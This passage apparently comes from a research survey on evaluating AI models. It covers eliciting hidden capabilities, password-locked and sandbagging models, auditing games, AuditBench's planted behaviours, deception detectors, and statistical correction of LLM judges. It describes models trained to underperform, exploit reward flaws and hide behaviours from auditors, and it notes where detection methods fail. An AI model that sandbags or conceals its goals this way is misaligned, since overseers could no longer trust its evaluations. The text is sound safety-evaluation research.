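*Elicitation* means trying to bring out more of a model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan, which includes fine-tuning, optimised prompts, several agents working together, and any tools that improve performance. The company says the effort should reflect the resources of people who might misuse the model. Evaluators can also train a version that doesn't refuse, since a refusal doesn't show what the model can do.

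*Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found larger score differences between elicitation methods than between model versions on certain tasks that involve taking actions. A capability claim that doesn't state the elicitation method therefore describes only one test configuration.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, adopt the common view that prompting gives a lower bound on a model's capability, while changing its weights or internal activations gives an upper-bound estimate. That estimate isn't a true bound, because it can be wrong in either direction. Fine-tuning may teach the model something new, so that it scores higher than any prompt could have achieved. It may also fail to bring out an ability the model has, for instance because nobody can write good training examples. An oracle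 would have to know the result of the best possible elicitation, and nobody can try every method.

### Models with a hidden ability

Evaluators can instead build a model whose hidden ability they know, and measure how much of it a method recovers. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with *password-locked* models, which they trained to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The gap runs from the score without the password, which is the comparator, to the score with it, which replaces the oracle's score. As with a ceiling model, the fraction recovered can exceed 100%, because further training can raise performance above the unlocked level.

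On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on demonstrations from one subject often unlocked performance on others. But demonstrations from a weaker model usually left performance well below the unlocked level, regardless of how many were used.

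The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where evaluators can recognise a good answer but can't write one. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding but did worse on competition mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce. This is a problem for testing abilities beyond the human level, because nobody can demonstrate them.

In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King compared several methods on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered school science questions.

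| Method | Gap recovered, lowest to highest of the eleven models |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 90% to 103% |
| Setting an internal coordinate to its unlocked value | 94% to 101% |
| Setting the same coordinate to zero | 6% to 101% |
| Adding random noise | 0% to 3% |

The second method starts with about 40 pairs of runs, one locked and one unlocked, and finds the direction $v$ in which the model's activations differ. It then replaces an activation $h$ with

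$$h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^\star v,$$

where $t^\star$ is the coordinate along $v$ in the unlocked runs. In one model the coordinate was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the coordinate had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then jumped. Setting it to zero covers only 29% of the distance, which explains why that often fails. An earlier benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) had found that adding a fixed amount to the activations didn't work, while fine-tuning did.

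The researchers had a large advantage in reaching the figure of 94% to 101%, because they used the password to produce the unlocked runs. An evaluator who has the password doesn't need elicitation. When the researchers took the unlocked runs from a different task, answering harmless science questions, they recovered about 90% of a hidden ability to answer questions about hazardous subjects. They recovered only about 28% with a reference obtained without the password, which is the more relevant figure for someone who suspects a real model of hiding an ability.

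Every method the researchers tried failed on a harder type of model, which has an additional defence that disrupts its internal activations whenever the password is missing. Fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap, and setting the coordinate made performance slightly worse, although the password still unlocked nearly full performance. On another group's model of this type, the coordinate method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when measured only by the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model had to write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35%.

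### A blind test that included innocent models

Recovering a hidden ability is easier than telling whether a model was hiding one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested both. *Sandbagging* means concealing one's true capabilities in a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a trigger. Without its trigger, Cedar imitated a smaller model on many tasks, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises. The red team had to show that, on at least one task, each scored at least 10 percentage points higher with its trigger.

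The other three models were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

| | Sandbagging models flagged | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
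| With training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The detection rate was 50% both times, but the team flagged benign models more often than sandbagging ones. In the first phase, the only model the team cleared was Cedar. One model it wrongly flagged was a copy of a small, well-known model, padded to look larger. The team expected a model of that apparent size to do better and was 95% confident it was sandbagging.

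Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, though the researchers tried this on Oak's hacking exercises only after the game. It also raised a benign model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. Oak's score rose by about 35 points, while its trigger raised it by only 13, so the fraction recovered would be about 270%. Much of that gain can't be ability the lock was hiding. Training the models not to refuse recovered nothing, because they were giving wrong answers rather than refusing.

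The higher score is enough for an evaluator who only wants a better estimate of capability. To tell whether the model was sandbagging, the evaluator also has to know how much the same training would raise an honest model's score. The game had only five models and one blue team, so it can't provide reliable rates for either kind of model.

### Searching for planted behaviours

In these tests, the evaluators knew what kind of problem to look for, but audits for hidden objectives are more open-ended. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, human teams examined a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Such games are hard to repeat because a team that knows the answer can't play again.

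Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Some models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, producing 56 models.

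The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it named ten possible behaviours, and another model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each tool.

| Access | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus help continuing raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus help writing the start of the model's replies | 51.6% |
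| Chat, plus a change to activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

In the second and third rows, another model wrote varied inputs for the investigator. Without these inputs, the same techniques did no better than chat alone. Tools that read or changed the investigated model's activations were less useful overall than the best tools that used only its text. This is convenient for outside auditors, who generally couldn't inspect the internals of unreleased models as of October 2025, according to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025).

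The models' training affected the investigator's success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

The success rates also varied greatly between behaviours. Using chat alone, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in only 17. An investigator that always found half the behaviours and never found the rest would average 50%, and repeating its audit wouldn't help.

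These rates don't measure the chance that an alarm is correct, because every model in the suite has a planted behaviour and the judge knows what it is. In a real audit, someone would have to test all ten suggestions without knowing the answer. Some suggestions might also be right by luck, since flattery is a reasonable guess for any chatbot. A matched null would measure how often this happens by running the investigator on the original model and scoring its ten guesses against each of the 14 behaviours.

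### Checking that the planted property is there

A failed search is little evidence against a method if the model doesn't have the behaviour being searched for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% interval for how much more often it did so than the original model had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 models met both conditions.

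*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for models used to test whether a method can recover hidden abilities. A few turns of prompting should not be enough to reveal the ability; otherwise, a method may succeed only because the ability was poorly hidden. The training must also leave the ability intact, since no method could recover it if it had been destroyed. Finally, the model should withhold answers only on questions its overseer would also get wrong, because failing easy questions would reveal that it was withholding answers.

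Training a model to have a planted property can also damage its general abilities. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 models that others had trained to follow hidden decision rules, and retrained each with a method that did less of this damage. The *logit lens*, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, tended to become more useful for finding the rule in the models whose general knowledge and conversation improved most. So where the logit lens did poorly on the original models, the damage was part of the reason.

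A behaviour can be much easier to find in some models than in others, even when the models show it equally often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. Tools that read activations still did far better on some models than on others, and no training method consistently made quirks easiest to detect. The quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed the training for them into the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a quirk would arise naturally.

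An evaluator should therefore measure the planted property with and without its trigger before testing any detector. The evaluator should also compare the model's general abilities with those of the original model, and report results separately for each training method, just as results on simulated data are reported separately for each setting.

### When a false statement is deceptive

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what the model does, but to test a deception detector they also need labels for why the model does it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A false answer alone doesn't meet that definition, even if the model gives the right answer elsewhere.

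If developers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may learn only to respond to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden, and that need not have any idea what its owner believes.

The model may also be role-playing. One benchmark casts a model as a secret agent, tells it that classified documents may have been compromised, and has the president ask whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it wrote the reply like a scene in a novel, describing its own posture and steady voice. The benchmark would label this reply dishonest, though it is unclear whether the model was trying to deceive anyone.

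Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so under most questioning. They think the prompt probably changed its belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was false but honest.

Fine-tuning doesn't remove these problems, because it directly shapes a model's behavior but not its beliefs. Training on documents that describe a fact as true only sometimes produces a lasting belief, so evaluators have to test for the belief as they would in any other model. If they have also trained the model to hide the belief, they can't test for it by asking the model.

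A written plan to deceive gives a clearer label. But a detector tested only on such cases may have learned to recognise talk of deception, and could miss a model that deceives without writing down its reasons. Evaluators can also change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes too. If a model gives a false answer only when the listener can't check it and would act on it, the answer is less likely to be a reflex.

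In the auditing game, a detector that read activations consistently gave Cedar high deception scores, but it also reacted to double negatives in a benign model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also reports that such detectors vary between models and generalise poorly between types of deception. Smith and colleagues think password-locked models probably act by reflex. If so, Cedar's scores would be useful evidence that the detector responded to one kind of planted underperformance, but they wouldn't measure intent.

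### Planted and natural properties

The main objection to all these tests is that planted properties may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may change a small and readable part of a model, while a natural problem could be more diffuse. Greenblatt and colleagues found some evidence for the objection in a toy task. Models locked throughout training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning afterwards, though the amount was still small.

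But planted properties can also be harder to find. Cedar's makers trained it directly to imitate a weaker model, so it could sandbag without reasoning about it in its written answers. If a model sandbagged to achieve some goal, its answers might reveal the plan. The damage that Wang, Bau and Wallace measured also made some planted rules harder to read. So a detection rate on planted cases is not a reliable upper limit on the rate for natural ones.

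A common reply to the objection is that planted cases can at least eliminate bad methods, since a method that fails on easy cases won't work on hard ones. This is a good argument if the property is present and the planted case is easier for the method being tested. It supports not relying on prompting alone to check for sandbagging, because prompting can fail to restore a model's full performance even when training on one example does. The argument is weaker for deception detectors, because a detector that misses a trained reflex could still detect strategic deception if the two have little in common inside the model, as may be the case.

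Results may not transfer between planted cases. Le, Tan and Williams-King found a direction separating honest from sandbagging runs in models that were prompted to underperform. Using this direction on models trained to underperform recovered about 0% of the performance gap, compared with 96% to 104% when the direction was found and used in the same kind of model. If we don't know what causes natural sandbagging, we can't tell which of these figures applies to it.

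### What a detection rate says about a real model

A method's detection rate matters when an investigator finds no harmful behaviour in a real model. If the investigator does find one and can reproduce it, the model has that behaviour regardless of the detection rate.

Let $p$ be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a hidden behaviour of the relevant kind. Let $d$ be the chance that the audit would detect it, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm on a model without one. After an audit that raises no alarm, the chance is

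$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose $p$ and $f$ are both 10%. The first two detection rates below come from AuditBench. Applying them here assumes that someone can pick out the correct one from the investigator's ten suggestions.

| Detection rate that applies to the real model | Chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 58.0%, the average with the best tool | 4.9% |
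| 22.2%, the average on the hardest kind of model | 8.8% |
| 10%, no better than the false alarm rate | 10% |

An evaluator can't choose between these rows using planted models alone. An honest evaluator reports the result for each kind of planted model and explains which kind they think the real model resembles, and why. The report might read: "We found no hidden behaviour. On test models that had learned their behaviour from conversations and had been trained not to confess, the same audit succeeded in 22% of runs."

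The small number of behaviours also limits what can be concluded from a detection rate. Each tool has 896 runs, 16 on each of 56 models, but they cover only 14 behaviours. Even if an audit found all 14 every time, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar behaviours it would miss would be about 19%, because $0.81^{14}$ is about 0.05. This calculation assumes that the 14 are a random sample of the behaviours that matter, but the researchers chose them, and a real model may have a problem that nobody thought to plant.

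## Checking a metric in use with few true labels or none

Tests on planted properties measure how well a metric performs on models built for the test. For many targets, an evaluator can also check the metric on real outputs by paying experts to label a small random sample.

### Correcting a judge with a small audit

Suppose a judge has graded 10,000 of a model's outputs and passed 80% of them. Experts then audit another 200 outputs picked at random from the same source. The judge passes 80% of these as well, but the experts find only 72% acceptable, so the judge's pass rate on the audited outputs is 8 points too high. Subtracting this error from its pass rate on the 10,000 gives an estimate that 72% of them are acceptable.

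*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of this correction and a measure of its uncertainty. Let $\hat p$ be the judge's pass rate on the $N$ unaudited outputs. For each of the $n$ audited outputs, let $\hat Y_j$ be the judge's verdict and $Y_j$ the experts', with 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. The estimate of the true rate $\theta$ is

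$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\hat Y_j - Y_j).$$

Here the estimate equals the experts' figure, because the judge passed the same share of both sets. If the judge had passed 84% of the audited outputs, the estimate would have been 80 − (84 − 72) = 68%. The higher pass rate would suggest that the audited outputs happened to be better than usual, and the correction allows for that.

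The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree about individual outputs, which the two pass rates don't reveal. Suppose the 200 verdicts were as follows:

| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

They disagree on 24 outputs, a rate $d$ of 12%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the exact variance, which simplifies to

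$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d - (p-\theta)^2}{n} = \frac{0.16}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.12 - 0.0064}{200} = 0.000584.$$

The standard error is the square root of this, 2.4 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so having the judge grade more outputs would barely reduce it.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 outputs | 80% | 79.2% to 80.8% |
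| Experts alone, 200 outputs | 72% | 65.8% to 78.2% |
| PPI | 72% | 67.3% to 76.7% |

The interval from the judge alone is by far the narrowest, but it is centred on the wrong value. PPI is as precise as using about 345 expert labels without a judge.

PPI can also do worse than the labels alone. If the judge had wrongly passed 38 of the audited outputs and wrongly failed 22, the estimate would still be 72%, but its standard error would be 3.9 points, compared with 3.2 for the experts alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

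$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{audit}}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the share that the experts accept and $\hat p_{\text{audit}}$ the judge's pass rate on the audited outputs. With $\lambda = 0$ this ignores the judge, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is ordinary PPI. The best weight is 0.76 for the judge in the table, which makes the 200 labels worth about 375. For the less accurate judge it is 0.21, and the labels are worth about 207.

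All of this requires the audited outputs to be a random sample of the outputs that the estimate describes. If the experts look only at outputs that users complained about, the judge's average error on those outputs may differ greatly from its average error overall. The audit also can't be too small, because the usual intervals rely on a normal approximation and the best $\lambda$ has to be estimated from the same few labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that PPI sometimes does worse than ordinary statistics when labels are very scarce. Its software therefore reports no statistics from a judge with fewer than 15 labelled items. Even when that minimum is met, the intervals may be too wide to be useful.

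PPI can also correct metrics that don't use a judge. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), a parser extracts each model's final answer from its text, and the researchers use PPI to correct for the parser's mistakes.

A random sample may not be the best choice when the evaluator wants to know how strongly a judge's scores correlate with human ratings, rather than the average quality of the outputs. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) draw 20 random subsets and calculate how well the judge agrees with several other language models on each. People then label the subset on which this agreement is closest to its value over all the items. On average, this reduced the estimation error by 18.7% compared with a random subset, or achieved the same error with 32.5% fewer labels. The method lacks PPI's guarantee of no systematic error, and it works only if a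 subset that is typical of agreement between models is also typical of agreement between the judge and people.

### Reusing one audit for two models

Auditing every model separately is expensive, so an evaluator may want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. In the audit above, the judge passes $q_1 = 140/144$ of the acceptable outputs and fails $q_0 = 36/56$ of the unacceptable ones. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from epidemiology, converts any pass rate $p$ into an estimate of the true rate:

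$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

With $p = 0.8$ this again gives 72%. The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 0.615 here. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

Suppose a second model's outputs are also acceptable 72% of the time, but its bad outputs are more persuasive, so the judge fails only half of them. The judge passes 84% of this model's outputs, and the reused correction turns 84% into 78.5%. The models are equally good, yet the second appears to lead by 4 points before the correction and by 6.5 after it. The formula divides any such difference by $J$, so it enlarges the difference most when the judge is weak.

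*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a much larger distortion in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and Mistral Large judged their answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's.

| Method | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.003 |
| Judge's verdicts without correction | −0.127 | −0.046 |
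| One audit used for both models | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| PPI++ with a separate audit for each model | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |

On biology, a shared audit would have led an evaluator to conclude confidently that the better model was far worse. Separate audits got the sign of the difference right but overstated its size, and the interval just missed the true value.

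On biology, the judge's $J$ was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, a clear warning against sharing an audit between the two models. On maths, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for their difference included zero, but the shared audit still produced a false winner. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them, with intervals, and treating a small difference as necessary but not sufficient for sharing an audit. Measuring $J$ for each model requires labels from each model, so checking whether an audit can be shared uses many of the labels that sharing would save.

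### Why a weak judge at most doubles the value of the labels

Audits are most expensive for the strongest models because only a few experts can recognise their mistakes. The available judges are also likely to be weaker than these models. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how much such a judge can help.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With an unlimited number of judged outputs and the best weight $\lambda$, the variance of the estimate is

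$$(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}.$$

The experts' labels alone would give a variance of $\theta(1-\theta)/n$, so adding the judge makes each label worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels used without it. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can do better if the verdicts are all it uses from the judge. In the worked example $\rho^2$ is 0.477, so each label can be worth at most 1.91 labels.

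Their main theorem is that $\rho^2 \le 0.5$ if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model. Substituting 0.5 into $1/(1-\rho^2)$ gives the factor of two.

The 0.5 has a simple explanation. Let $c$ be the share of outputs that are wrong but that the judge passes, $d$ the share that are right but that it fails, and $f$ the share that are wrong and that it fails. The judge is mistaken on a share $c + d$ and the model on a share $c + f$. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, then $d \ge f$. In other words, at least half of the outputs that the judge fails are actually right. For yes-or-no verdicts, the squared correlation is the product of two differences:

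$$\rho^2 = \big[P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{failed}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{passed})\big] \times \big[P(\text{failed} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{failed} \mid \text{right})\big].$$

When the correlation is positive, the first bracket is at most $P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{failed})$, which is at most one half, and the second is at most 1, so their product is at most one half. Requiring the judge to be right at least half the time rules out a judge that is wrong so often that reversing its verdicts would be informative.

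For example, suppose a model is right on 95 of 100 questions, and the judge fails all five wrong answers along with five right ones. The judge agrees with the truth 95% of the time, $\rho^2$ is 0.474, and each label is as useful as 1.9 labels without the judge. A judge that passes a random 95% of the answers would agree with the truth 90.5% of the time on average, and its average pass rate would be exactly right. But its expected correlation with the truth is zero, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that a judge will save labels.

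The limit applies only when outputs are scored right or wrong, the estimate is unbiased, a random sample of outputs is labelled, and the method does not model how the judge's verdicts depend on the question. When the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove the same limit only for PPI++, under a similar condition on the judge.

The condition most likely to fail in practice is that the judge is no more accurate than the model, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each true label as useful as up to four labels used without the judge. A thorough set of software tests can therefore be far more useful than a language model's rating of the code.

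In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, the factor usually stayed below two even where the theorem didn't require it, as when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. It exceeded two mainly when strong judges assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Sampling separately from different groups of questions rarely helped by more than another factor of two, compared with the same sampling without a judge. Doubling the number of labels narrows an interval by only 29%, so a weak judge would at best reduce a margin of 6 points to just over 4.

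Relying on the judge without any labels would be worse. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 true-or-false questions. Model A is right on the same 80 and 5 others, and model B is right on the same 80 and 10 others. The judge marks an answer as correct when it matches the judge's own, so A scores 95 and B scores 90. This ranks the two models in the wrong order, and more questions of the same kind would make the evaluator more confident in the mistake.

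### When the labels are noisy

So far, the experts have always been right. If their ratings contain random errors, even a perfect metric can't correlate perfectly with them. Let $r$ be the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from true quality. If the errors are unrelated to both the true quality and the metric, then

$$\text{correlation with the ratings} = \text{correlation with true quality} \times \sqrt{r}.$$

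With $r = 0.64$, a perfect metric correlates with the ratings at 0.8. A metric that correlates with the ratings at 0.6 correlates with true quality at 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Averaging the ratings of three such raters raises the perfect metric's correlation to 0.92.

An evaluator can estimate $r$ by having two people rate the same outputs. If the raters are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the correlation between their ratings is $r$. In this example, their ratings would correlate at 0.64, while a perfect metric would correlate with either rater's at 0.8. A metric can therefore agree with people better than they agree with each other without anything being wrong.

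Correlations with human ratings are hard to compare between tasks when the ratings differ in reliability. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, collected ratings in ten languages for texts that language models had rewritten in another writer's style. They measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha for ratings of whether a text was usable ranged from 0.39 in Japanese to 0.94 in Swahili. A metric with the same correlation in both languages could be much closer to the best possible result in Japanese than in Swahili.

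They propose a score that takes this into account. They convert each metric's output into a prediction of the human rating, then compare the prediction's accuracy on new texts with a lower reference point, a constant guess, and an upper one, the average agreement between raters. Language-model judges had clearly higher correlations with the ratings than simpler metrics did, but after this conversion, some simple metrics predicted the style ratings at least as well. A good metric can exceed the upper reference point, just as it can exceed a ceiling model, because it may predict the average rating better than one rater does.

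Raters can also make systematic errors, which averaging doesn't remove. PPI then corrects the judge to match the experts' standard instead of the truth. If the experts in the first example, who accepted 72% of outputs, had missed a quarter of the unacceptable ones, only 63% of outputs would actually be acceptable.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

An evaluator with no true labels may try to correct for a known bias, such as many judges' preference for long answers, by removing the effect of length from the scores. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that this helped on a data set where length had nothing to do with quality. On a set of machine-written summaries, where human quality scores rose with length, the same correction made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. The evaluator therefore also needs to know whether long answers are better, and that takes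 labels.

Another approach is to ask several raters and infer their accuracy from how often they agree. Take three raters who give yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose each is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, and their errors are independent. If rater $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, raters $i$ and $j$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $A_{ij}$ satisfies

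$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1).$$

Three raters give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first rater is

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12} - 1)(2A_{13} - 1)}{2A_{23} - 1}.$$

Suppose the first two raters agree on 74% of outputs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The right-hand side is then $0.48 \times 0.32/0.24 = 0.64$, so $2a_1 - 1 = 0.8$ and the first rater is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. It needs no true labels, but the evaluator must assume that the raters are usually right, because raters with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates.

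In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that allows any number of categories and different error rates for each. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then makes a new guess that gives reliable raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. In 1980, S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed that two diagnostic tests are enough to estimate their error rates if both are used in two populations where the disease is not equally common. Each population supplies three independent frequencies, and the resulting six match the number of unknowns: the share of sick people in each population and two error rates for each test. The tests must have the same error rates in both populations, and their errors must be independent once the true state is known.

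Language-model judges can violate both assumptions. If an evaluator used the outputs of two models as the two populations, the judges' error rates might differ between the two models, as they did for Gemma and Qwen on biology. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, as they did in Iyengar's data on MATH-500.

Shared errors can make the estimated accuracy much too high. Suppose three judges are all wrong on the same 20% of outputs, and each is right 95% of the time on the rest, independently of the others. Each judge's true accuracy is then $0.8 \times 0.95 = 76\%$. Any two of them agree on all of the outputs they share errors on and on 90.5% of the rest, or 92.4% overall. Applying the formula to this agreement rate gives an estimated accuracy of 96% for each judge.

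The three judges' agreement rates fit the independent model perfectly, so an evaluator can't tell from them that the estimate is 20 points too high. With more judges, an evaluator can detect some kinds of dependence, for instance when two judges agree unusually often. But if every judge makes the same mistake on an output, the verdicts look the same as if every judge were right.

A small audit can expose the problem. If experts label 50 randomly chosen outputs, a judge with 96% accuracy should be right on about 48 of them and a judge with 76% accuracy on about 38, a difference too large to be explained by chance. If nobody can label even 50 outputs, the judges' independence remains an assumption, and it is unlikely to hold for judges that learned from similar data.

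### Consistency checks on forecasters

The true answer to a forecasting question may not be known for years. Until then, an evaluator can at least check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. A model that gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and a 70% chance of not winning has made at least one bad forecast, whoever wins.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules of this kind. One is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Another is that the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both. They asked about the related events in separate queries, so no query included the model's earlier answers.

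They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives an event the probability $x$ and its opposite the probability $y$, this profit is

$$-2\log\!\left(\sqrt{x(1-y)} + \sqrt{(1-x)\,y}\right).$$

The first measure is zero when $x + y = 1$. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. A second measure compares the violation with the random variation expected from a forecaster that simulates the future many times and counts the results.

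To test whether consistency predicts accuracy, the researchers used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. The answers became known between May and August 2024, after the training data of every model tested ended. The forecasters used eight models from that period, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without written reasoning. The researchers measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (lower is better). In the table, a high correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

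| Metric | Correlation with Brier score, website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A times probability of B given A | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "A and B" against A and B separately | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" against A and B separately | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
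| Error rate on the college part of MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The second measure of violation gave higher correlations for the combined checks, 0.85 and 0.66. Consistency therefore predicted accuracy somewhat better than a general knowledge test did, but individual checks varied so much that choosing the wrong one would have been useless or misleading. The 0.92 correlation is the highest of 40 published for individual checks, so it is probably partly due to luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same check also did well on the news questions.

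These correlations are calculated across a small number of forecasters. Paleka and colleagues say they may arise partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The correlations give some support for using consistency to choose between forecasters, but they don't show that a consistent answer to a particular question is more likely to be right.

A forecaster can also be consistent but inaccurate. One that answers 50% to everything passes the check on opposites and several others, yet its Brier score is always 0.25, no better than guessing. The researchers tried to make GPT-4o mini more accurate by adjusting its forecasts to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. Training a model to pass these checks could therefore make them useless as a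 metric, as happens when developers optimise against a flawed reward model.

They also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028. Once the answers to those questions are known, anyone with a record of the forecasts can see whether the relationship holds over several years.

### A known contrast in place of labels

Consistency checks need logically connected questions, so they can't test whether a chatbot's replies are safe. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) consider a Norwegian public agency that must choose between language models without a suitable safety benchmark in Norwegian. In their tool, SimpleAudit, one model acts as an auditor, playing a user and probing the model under test over several turns. A third model then judges the conversation on a five-step scale, and the tool converts the average grade to a score from 0 to 100.

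The researchers had no labels to compare the scores with, so they required the scores to pass three other tests. They used eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law and ran every combination of models ten times.

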